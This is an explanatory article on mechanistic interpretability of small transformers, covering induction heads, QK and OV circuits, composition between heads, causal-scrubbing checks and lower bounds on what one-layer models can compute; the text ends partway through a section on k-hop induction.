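# Reverse-engineering small transformers to explain pattern-matching in large language models

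## What is to be explained, and why researchers start with small models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by inspecting its weights and internal activity. Most of them now study transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large transformer has billions of weights, so some researchers first analyze transformers with one or two layers and then check whether their findings hold for larger ones. The best-known finding is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and copies whatever came next.

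The opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* shows the kind of behaviour such a component might explain. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how well language models predicted each piece of the passage as training went on. During one short stretch of training, the models became much better at predicting "leys", the end of "The Dursleys", when the name had already appeared. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" the first two times, and the models predicted "Dursley" again. This mistake is what we would expect from a model that predicts whatever followed last time, rather than one reciting the book from memory. An explanation would identify the computation inside the network that carries out this rule.

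### How a transformer predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands. "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens, of which "leys" is the last. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came:

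L_t = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model's loss on a token is 0.69 nats if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.3 nats if it gave it one tenth. Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats means raising the probability of the right token by a factor of about 1.5.

For each position in the text the transformer carries along a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token at that position. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token (a logit), and the model converts the scores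 into probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a standard layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer and h_next is the residual stream after it. Since the layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the components added, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

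The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head compares a "query" computed from that position with a "key" computed from each position up to and including it, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The head "attends to" the positions with large weights. It then collects information from the positions in proportion to their weights and writes it into the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separate from what it passes on, so analysts can study each on its own.

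The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same non-linear transformation to the vector at each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any use of an earlier "Dursleys" must involve at least one of them. Heads in later layers can also use the output of heads in earlier layers. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer model has 24 heads, and the largest model, with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, has 1,600.

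### What counts as pattern-matching

Some writers use "pattern matching" very broadly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, applies the term to everyday causal reasoning in both people and language models. Work on induction heads concerns pattern matching in a narrower sense, continuing a pattern present in the input. Even this narrower sense includes three behaviours that may not share a mechanism.

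Verbatim repetition is the simplest pattern, and it is common in ordinary text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) give the examples of "the Dursleys" and of "public static void" in Java code. They examined 41.7 billion tokens of training text and found that 31.7 percent of tokens, together with the token just before them, repeated a pair from earlier in the same window of text. A model therefore has a great deal to gain from learning to copy continuations.

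In approximate repetition, the continuation corresponds to earlier text without being identical to it. Translation is the usual example. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, point out that copying one token at a time does not suit translation well, because the French for "potatoes" may take four tokens and the English two. They also note that even exact copying can happen in two ways. A person copying a string of jumbled letters has to go letter by letter, but can copy "the false azure in the windowpane" by understanding the words and writing them out. When a model copies a meaningful sentence correctly, we therefore cannot tell from the copy alone which way it used.

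A model can also infer a task from examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built prompts from input-output pairs that all follow one unstated rule, such as matching a word with its opposite or a country with its capital. Each prompt ended with an input that lacked its output. Researchers call these few-shot prompts because they contain only a few examples.

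Few-shot tasks can be extractive or abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the right continuation is "pen", the first word of its group. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply an answer that is not in the prompt, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The two kinds seem to draw on different parts of a model. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that removing MLP layers from trained models hurt performance on an abstractive task, while performance on an extractive one held up even with a large proportion of those layers gone.

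When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one will often appear among the solved examples by chance, so a model can solve a nominally abstractive task by copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with prompts in which no example shared the answer to the final question.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is any improvement in prediction that comes from the input text rather than from a change in the model's weights. Researchers measure it in two ways.

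Few-shot accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right when the prompt contains several solved examples of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ten examples per prompt and averaged the accuracy over 19 tasks.

The token-loss difference needs no tasks at all. It compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens in ordinary text:

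token-loss difference = L_50 − L_500

L_50 is the average loss at the 50th token of a text and L_500 the average loss at the 500th, so a positive value of L_50 − L_500 means that the model predicts better when it has more text. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token a model can have identified the language and the type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token texts they used. They subtracted L_50 from L_500 and called the result the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and gave the measure its present name so that readers wouldn't confuse it with few-shot accuracy.

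The confusion matters because the token-loss difference can be the same in models of very different sizes. Olsson and colleagues found a value of roughly 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, well before the measurement starts. A mechanism could therefore explain the whole token-loss difference and still leave out much of what sets large models apart. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the heads with the most influence on one measure had much less influence on the other. Interpreting a claim that a component "drives in-context learning" therefore requires knowing which measure the researchers used.

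### Ablation and activation patching

Most experiments on trained models use one of two interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the loss rises or accuracy falls, the model was relying on that component.

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs and replaces a component's activity in the second run with its activity from the first. If the output moves towards the first run's output, the component carries information that matters to the difference between the two outputs.

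Both can miss things. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours have several redundant pathways, so ablating the part that normally produces a behaviour may have little effect.

### The case for small models, and the worry about them

Elhage and colleagues studied only attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers, and limited them to two layers at most. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. Without MLPs, nearly the whole computation reduces to products of matrices, which the researchers could multiply out into tables that relate tokens directly to other tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries. That is too many for anyone to keep in mind, but each entry has a definite meaning, and a researcher can search the whole table instead of guessing from a few sample inputs. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion,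 who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that it gave "a very nice characterization of how they work in the very simple case".

Small models also take little enough compute that researchers can train them repeatedly. Olsson and colleagues trained twelve, with one to six layers, and saved 200 snapshots of each, which let them follow the heads as they formed. For their six larger models, they had 14 or 15 snapshots each. They could also change a small model's design, retrain it and see what happened, and they could ablate its heads one by one, which they did not do for the larger models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the model does, because a larger model has more heads and each test run takes longer. They estimate that it rises with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand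 times as much compute to test.

The worry about studying small models is that a large model may do the same thing in a different way. For example, in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of heads that behave like induction heads but find their target by calculating with positions in the text. Their own small models could not have learned that method because those models do not add position information to the residual stream.

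Attention-only models have no MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, so studying these models cannot show what MLP layers do. A large model also has room for many more combinations of heads than a small one, and some of them might continue patterns by methods that two layers cannot express. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues conclude that induction becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs, though they think the core principle stays the same.

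### The 2022 proposal

An induction head in the strict sense follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token A came before token B earlier in the text, then at the next A the head makes B more likely. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain heads with a looser version of the rule:

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

A* and B* only have to resemble A and B in some way that the model represents. Suppose a model is translating an English sentence into French and has just written one French word, A. A head of this kind would find the matching English word, A*, attend to the English word after it, B*, and make its French translation, B, more likely. Differences in word order and token count complicate this, but the head still finds something similar to the current word and promotes a continuation similar to the one that followed it.

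Olsson and colleagues also made a bolder proposal, that such heads might provide most of the in-context learning in large models, by which they meant the improvement in loss from early to late tokens. They rated their evidence for this hypothesis as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

In large models, researchers also had to identify induction heads by behaviour alone, because they could not interpret the weights of models with MLPs. They showed a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualified if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability. The test is strict because knowledge of ordinary language cannot help with random tokens. But passing it does not establish how a head works internally or whether the model depends on that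 head for real text.

So the proposal involves several claims, which need different evidence:

1. **Large models contain induction heads.** The test on repeated random tokens can settle this for the strict rule. The looser rule needs further tests, with inputs that are similar but not identical.
2. **Large models build these heads the same way small models do.** Here researchers have to trace how a head finds its target, through the weights or by intervening on the earlier heads that feed it.
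3. **Large models need these heads to continue some patterns.** Ablation is the natural test: without the heads, the model should fail at particular kinds of continuation.
4. **These heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models.** This takes a measure of the total and an estimate of the heads' share, with other mechanisms ruled out as the source.

The claims grow in strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A model could depend heavily on induction heads but build them in a way no small model does, which would support the claim about need but refute the claim about construction. The claim about "most" is also incomplete without a stated measure, because the same heads might account for most of the difference in token loss but very little of the few-shot accuracy.

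## Reading the algorithm from the weights of one- and two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues first explained induction heads in a two-layer model whose weights they could read directly. They started with a model with no layers, added one attention layer, and then added a second. At each stage, they multiplied the weight matrices together to get matrices whose entries related tokens to other tokens. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, each working with 64 numbers per position, and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers.

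### No layers: which token follows which

We can write the current token as a one-hot vector t, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E turns t into a residual stream vector, and the final matrix W_U, the unembedding, turns that vector into logits. A model with no layers does nothing else:

logits = W_U W_E t

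The product W_U W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token. This model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is predict from how often each token follows that one in the training text. Training therefore pushes the table towards the logarithms of these frequencies, which are called bigram statistics. For example, the entry linking "Barack" to "Obama" should be high. Despite its name, the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, because the model would then predict that every token follows itself.

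The same product appears in every larger transformer, because the embedding stays in the residual stream to the end. In those models it often seems to cover word pairs like "Barack Obama", which general rules of grammar don't predict.

### One layer: path expansion and the two circuits

An attention head at position i gives each position j up to i a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights A_ij by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads at each position:

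score_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j
output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j. W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, W_V computes the 64 numbers to carry over, and W_O writes them back into the stream. These four matrices only act in pairs, so the researchers merged them into W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V.

In a one-layer model, the heads read nothing but embeddings, so x_j = W_E t_j. Leaving position information aside, substitution gives the model's whole output, summed over the heads h:

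logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j
score^h_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j

Path expansion, as Elhage and colleagues call it, turns a product of layers into a sum in which each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path from the zero-layer model, and each remaining term corresponds to a path through a single head.

The two matrices in brackets are the head's circuits. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives how strongly each token attends to every other token. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. If we record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second run, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

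Together, the circuits describe patterns made up of three tokens, which are an earlier token, the current token and the next one. The researchers call these skip-trigrams because any amount of text can come between the first token and the other two. They found these patterns by searching the tables for large entries. One was "Israel" … "K" → "nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

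Most of the behavior found in these models was copying. A head would attend to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raise that token's probability. One variant comes close to induction. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" when it follows an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph". This works because the earlier token contains both halves.

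### Measuring how much a head copies

Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads by looking at the eigenvalues of each OV circuit. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is an OV circuit and λ is positive, v is a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits. It might represent several spellings of one word, or plural nouns as opposed to singular ones. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

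The test can mislead because positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here contains each token's effect on its own logit. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV circuit with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The researchers also examined the diagonal directly and measured how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures agreed with the eigenvalue test, though the researchers did not think any measure captured copying perfectly.

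### Why "keep in mind" brings "keep in bay" with it

The split into two circuits leads to a specific kind of mistake. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is roughly a product of two factors:

effect(earlier, current, next) ≈ f₁(earlier, current) × f₂(earlier, next)

The QK circuit supplies f₁ and the OV circuit supplies f₂, and neither involves all three tokens. Suppose one head helps the model predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must make "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

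Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables. They did not measure how much these errors increase the model's loss, and other heads or the bigram table may partly cancel them. Still, the weights explain why "at mind" had become more likely, which would be hard to work out from the model's output alone.

### Three ways for heads to combine

One attention layer cannot carry out the induction rule in general. The rule predicts B after the sequence A B C A and C after A C B A. In a one-layer model, the score between the final A and an earlier B is a fixed entry in the QK table, whatever came before B. A head that ignores position will therefore attend to B and C in the same proportions in both sequences and make the same prediction. A head that attends more to tokens a certain distance back could distinguish these two sequences, but it would fail when the distance between repeats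 changed. Theorists have since proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer model that can do the task.

With a second layer, heads can read what earlier heads wrote. This can happen in three ways:

- **Q-composition:** an earlier head's output goes into the later head's queries, and so affects what the later head searches for.
- **K-composition:** an earlier head's output goes into the later head's keys, and so affects which positions match the search.
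- **V-composition:** an earlier head's output goes into the later head's values, and so affects what the later head passes on.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair behaves like one additional head, with attention pattern A^(h₂)A^(h₁) and OV matrix W_OV^(h₂)W_OV^(h₁). Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For instance, two heads that each attend to the previous token together carry information forward two places.

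### How an induction head finds its target

An induction head depends on K-composition with a previous-token head, which writes into each position which token came just before it. If the previous-token head p works perfectly, the residual stream after the first layer contains

x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV^p W_E t_(j−1)

plus whatever the other heads wrote. The second-layer head computes its scores as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Multiplying this out gives four terms, because each side can contribute its own token or its predecessor. One of the four is

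t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^p W_E) t_(j−1)

This term compares the current token with the predecessor of position j. If the matrix in brackets gives every token a high score against itself, the head attends to the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current token, which hold the tokens to copy. Elhage and colleagues write the term as Id ⊗ A^(h₋₁) ⊗ W, where Id keeps the query side at its own position, A^(h₋₁) shifts the key side by one position, and W is the matrix in brackets.

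The previous-token head needs position information. These models add sine and cosine values for each position to the vectors that produce the queries and keys. For a single frequency ω, position j contributes the pair (cos ωj, sin ωj), and moving forward one position rotates the pair by ω. The head's W_QK can compensate for that rotation, so that the score between a query at position i and a key at position j becomes cos(ω(i − 1 − j)), which is highest when j = i − 1. Adding several frequencies together makes the previous token's score clearly higher than the rest.

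We can work through the sequence A B C A by hand, using the one-hot vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). We assume that the first layer has stored each position's predecessor in a separate part of the residual stream. That part is empty at position 1, which has no predecessor. At position 4 the query is A. We also assume that a match between the query and a stored predecessor scores 5, and anything else scores 0.

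| Position | Token | Predecessor in the key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 148.4/151.4 ≈ 0.98. The head then copies what it attends to. If its OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of a fully attended token, B gains about 4.9, A about 0.07 and C about 0.03. In a vocabulary of these three tokens, B then has a probability of about 0.98.

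The score has to grow with the length of the text. Among 500 positions with one match, a score of 5 would give the right position only 23 percent of the attention, while a score of 10 would give it 98 percent. The calculation also assumes that the current token has appeared before. If it hasn't, all the scores are 0, and our toy head would spread its attention evenly and copy a little from every position. The induction heads in the trained model avoid this by attending to a special token at the start of the text, which has almost no effect on the output.

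This circuit is the simplest version. Some two-layer models also have a head that attends a little further back than the previous token. An induction head that uses it can match the token before the current one too, and so attend more to earlier passages with a longer match. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of the circuit, also describes a version that uses Q-composition, in which the first head passes on the position of the earlier A and the second head attends one place after it. That version needs position information in the residual stream, and the models here don't have it there.

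### Which heads combine, and a correction

To find out which heads were combining, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of what a first-layer head writes a second-layer head can read. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^(h₂) W_OV^(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK^(h₂)‖ · ‖W_OV^(h₁)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. From each value they subtracted what random matrices of the same shape would give. The published diagram showed a very simple picture: one first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, feeding the keys of several second-layer heads. Nothing else stood out.

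That diagram was wrong because the group's software reordered matrix factors when computing the Frobenius norm. Researchers reorder factors to compute eigenvalues, since a circuit matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 is too big for ordinary calculations. The matrix has a rank of at most 64, and the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so they can use a 64 × 64 matrix instead. Reordering isn't valid for the Frobenius norm because AB can be zero when BA is not.

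The software had accidentally measured how far a second-layer head's queries draw on the part of the residual stream that the first-layer head writes to. An induction head should score highly on that measure, so the faulty diagram highlighted the induction circuit and hid other connections. The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. Chris Olah, who led the project, later wrote in a comment on the post *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* that the bug had led the group to misunderstand the induction heads in this model. The account of the basic mechanism still holds, but this model does not show it in its simplest form.

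### Checks on the explanation

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads they had identified still attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. They weighted each head's attention by the size of the vector it moved, so that attention to the start token that had little effect would not obscure the pattern.

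This test confirms what the heads do. The researchers then used eigenvalues again to check the mechanism. If the explanation is right, an induction head should have positive eigenvalues in its OV circuit, because it copies, and in the K-composition term of its QK circuit, because it matches tokens with themselves. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both.

The researchers had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, which raises a concern about circularity. They answer that strong composition does not have to be positive. A norm stays the same if every entry of the matrix changes sign, so selecting heads by a norm cannot favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones. The faulty software also computed a norm, so the bug does not undermine this argument.

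Another check concerned V-composition. No single virtual head had looked important, but a model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 of them, and they might have mattered together. The researchers isolated their contribution by running the model several times:

1. They ran the model normally and saved every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed and saved each head's output, but added nothing to the residual stream. The loss in this run comes from the direct path alone.
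3. They ran it once more with the patterns fixed, and made each head add the output saved in the second run. Those outputs depend only on embeddings, so this run includes every path through a single head and no path through two.

The virtual heads contributed little, as measured by the gap between the loss in the third run and the model's normal loss. Of the paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads, which include the induction heads, looked the most important. The fixed attention patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the result does not measure those effects.

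The simple account did less well in a stricter test on a different two-layer attention-only model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. For every path that the simple account treats as irrelevant, the test replaced the input with input from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the loss would hardly change. The test used only text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. On this text, replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Keeping only the paths in the simple account recovered 35 percent of this difference.

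The researchers then tested the parts one at a time. Building the values from embeddings alone recovered 90 percent, building the keys from the previous-token head alone recovered 79 percent, and building the queries from embeddings alone recovered only 51 percent. Much of what the queries were missing came from three first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current token. These heads change how the residual stream represents that token, and the induction heads seem to have learned to read the changed version. When the researchers allowed for this, and also let the queries and keys draw on other first-layer heads and on the last three tokens, they recovered 86 percent.

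So even in a tiny trained model, an induction head can use much more than the two-step circuit. Olah comments that this was expected, because the group had always thought induction heads could match longer stretches of text. That seems fair, since the 2021 paper calls the simple circuit the minimal one. But the minimal circuit alone accounts for only about a third of what the heads contributed in the model with eight heads per layer.

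### What "understood" means here

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. In their words, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery." Anyone can look up what an entry does, but the researchers had no good way to summarize the roughly 2.5 billion entries in each expanded OV matrix.

Some entries are also hard to interpret in isolation. A head may have a zero where we expect a large number, because another head already performs that function. QK scores for different current tokens are not on a common scale, so we cannot rank them all in one list.

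*One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* raises the more basic objection that the effect of one skip-trigram depends on what else is in the text. Attention weights have to add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. The post gives the example of a language with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two together, and knowing only one of them leaves the odds at 50–50. No sum of separate skip-trigrams can therefore predict the last letter correctly in all four strings.

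A one-layer model with two heads can do this. When B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the head attends to C, which promotes T, or to D, which promotes F. The second head writes nothing when A is present. In strings that begin with B, it promotes F after C and T after D. To understand what C does in either head, we need to know how that head handles A and B.

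Olah welcomed the example and described the effect as skip-trigrams competing for attention. He compared them to proteins, where one that binds strongly can block another, but it is still correct to think of each as having a binding strength. The tables contain what we need to work out the model's predictions on a given text, but reading them one entry at a time can still give the wrong answer.

Large entries can mislead too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer model with an MLP, after replacing the MLP with an approximation made up of 4,096 more interpretable features. The expansion turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights linking tokens, positions, features and logits. In one example, the model had to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". On the direct path, the largest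 weight from "IN" pointed to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight had an effect, it made the prediction worse.

Such weights exist because the model represents thousands of tokens and features in a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so the connections it needs also create unneeded ones. Turner and colleagues could delete the least influential 70 percent of the weights while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats. Even so, they estimate that tens of millions of helpful weights remain, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. The 2021 search for skip-trigrams relied on large entries, and this result suggests that such a search should also check whether an entry improves predictions on real text.

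### Why the method does not carry over to large models

The expansion works because an attention-only model is linear once we fix its attention patterns. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each of its neurons, which no product of matrices can reproduce. A third of a standard model's parameters lie outside the MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues expected that their method could explain less than that, because many attention heads also interact with MLPs.

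Layer normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Each time a layer reads a vector from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the text, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths that run through different layers.

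Even without MLPs, the number of paths from input to logits grows exponentially with depth. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads, the size of the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied, has 41⁴⁰, or more than 10⁶⁴. Most of these presumably contribute almost nothing, but there are too many to check one by one. The number of terms in the attention scores of later layers grows in the same way, on both the query side and the key side.

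Researchers have extended weight analysis to parts of standard models. The first attention layer is the easiest to analyse, because its heads read the embeddings before any MLP has altered them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) fully accounts for layer normalisation in GPT-2's first layer, and reports that the heads there favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. *Interpreting LM parameters* splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simpler components and interprets many of them.

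Elhage and colleagues reported seeing the same construction in large models, with previous-token heads feeding induction heads through K-composition, but their published weight analysis covers only the small ones. Researchers studying large models often look at the heads' activity instead. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head does across a wide range of text. They note that heads are harder to visualize than single neurons, partly because each head combines two circuits.

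## Proofs about what small transformers can compute

Reading the weights explains one trained model at a time, but theorists have proved results about all transformers of a given size, whatever their weights. They have proved a lower bound on how large a one-layer model must be to perform induction, and have explicitly constructed far smaller two-layer models that can do it.

### The task and the lower bound

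Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define induction as a function on sequences. Given tokens x_1, …, x_n, the output at position i is

y_i = x_(j+1), where j is the last position before i with x_j = x_i

If the token has not occurred before, the output is a blank symbol, ⊥. For A B C A, the outputs are ⊥, ⊥, ⊥ and B. A model solves the task only if it is right at every position of every sequence. Trained heads follow a looser rule. The toy head in the worked example above, for instance, would split its attention equally among all earlier matches, while this task counts only the most recent one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

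Sanford and colleagues consider a one-layer transformer with h heads, an embedding dimension of m and p bits of precision. They prove that it can solve the task only if the product of the three grows at least in proportion to the length of the text:

h · m · p = Ω(n)

This holds even for a vocabulary of three symbols. The proof uses the transformer to solve a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits, f_1, …, f_k. Bob has a number i* between 1 and k and wants to know the bit f_i*. Alice can send Bob one message, but she doesn't know which bit he wants. There are 2^k possible strings, so if her message has fewer than k bits, two different strings must produce the same message, and Bob will be wrong about some bit of one of them. Alice therefore has to send at least k bits.

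Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob both know its weights, and they agree to run it on a sequence of this form:

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

Alice fills in the f positions with her bits, and Bob fills in the e positions with "?" at the index he wants and 0 everywhere else. If Alice's bits are 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The only earlier "?" comes just before f_2, so the correct output at the last position is f_2, which is 0.

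Bob can't run the model alone because he lacks Alice's bits. But each head's output at the last position is just a weighted average:

output = Σ_j w_j v_j / Σ_j w_j, with w_j = exp(q · k_j)

The query q comes from the final "?", which Alice and Bob both know. With only one layer, the key k_j and the value v_j depend only on j and the token at position j, so Alice can add up the terms for her positions without knowing Bob's index. For each head, she sends Bob m numbers for the weighted average of her values and one more for the logarithm of her total weight. Bob combines these with his own terms to compute the model's answer.

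Sanford and colleagues show that Alice can round each number to a few times p bits without spoiling the result. Her whole message then has at most C · h · m · p bits for some constant C. It must have at least k bits, and n = 2k + 1, so

h · m · p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

The argument fails when a key at one of Alice's positions depends on Bob's tokens. A previous-token head in an earlier layer creates this dependence by writing e_i into the position that holds f_i. Olsson and colleagues produced a similar effect within a single layer by mixing each position's key with the key of the position before it. With this change, their one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

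The same reduction works for other kinds of lookup. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies it to a one-layer model that reads a list of a graph's edges and must report where the only edge out of a given node leads. For this task, the product must grow with the number of edges. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) lists related bounds for one-layer models, some of which hold even with unlimited precision. It also cites a proof that small one-layer transformers can evaluate a function whose table appears in the context, so one layer is enough for some lookups. Induction is harder because the token to match and the token to copy are in different positions.

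### Whether the bound explains why real one-layer models fail

Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models did not form induction heads. They had 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number,

h · m · p = 12 × 768 × 16 = 147,456

A sequence of 8,191 tokens gives k = 4,095. The constant C is greater than 1, so the theorem requires a product of less than 4,095. The product for these models was 36 times that.

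Tailoring the argument to these models makes it stricter. With 12 heads and a stream of 768 numbers, each head would normally pass on only 64 numbers, so Alice needs to send 64 per head, and the product falls to 12,288. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each f_i can carry about 16 bits instead of one. At the full context length, Alice would then hold about 65,500 bits, and the bound might matter. But Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on texts of 512 tokens, where Alice would hold 255 × 16 = 4,080 bits, only about a third of 12,288. The bound alone therefore does not explain why the one-layer models failed to learn induction.

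One likely reason is that the theorem covers much more powerful models than these. It allows any function to turn the heads' outputs into an answer. If the heads could carry the whole text to the last position, that function could compute the answer by itself. An attention-only model has only a linear unembedding in its place, so the previous section's argument about A B C A and A C B A is more relevant to it.

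### Two layers, and chains of lookups

A two-layer transformer can do the task with a constant number of heads and a constant width for texts of any length n, as long as the vocabulary has no more than n symbols. Only the precision has to grow, in proportion to log n. Sanford and colleagues cite an explicit construction with one head in each layer, which uses the same general mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in trained weights. Some growth in precision is natural, because labelling 8,192 positions takes 13 bits and labelling twice as many takes 14. Doubling the length of the text doubles the bound for one layer but adds only a constant to the precision two layers need.

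The same three theorists also studied a harder version called k-hop induction, in which the model repeats the lookup k times. In the sequence B C A B D A, which ends in A, the previous A is at position 3, so the first hop leads to position 4, which holds the one-hop answer, B. The previous B is at position 1, so the second hop leads to position 2, which holds the two-hop answer, C.

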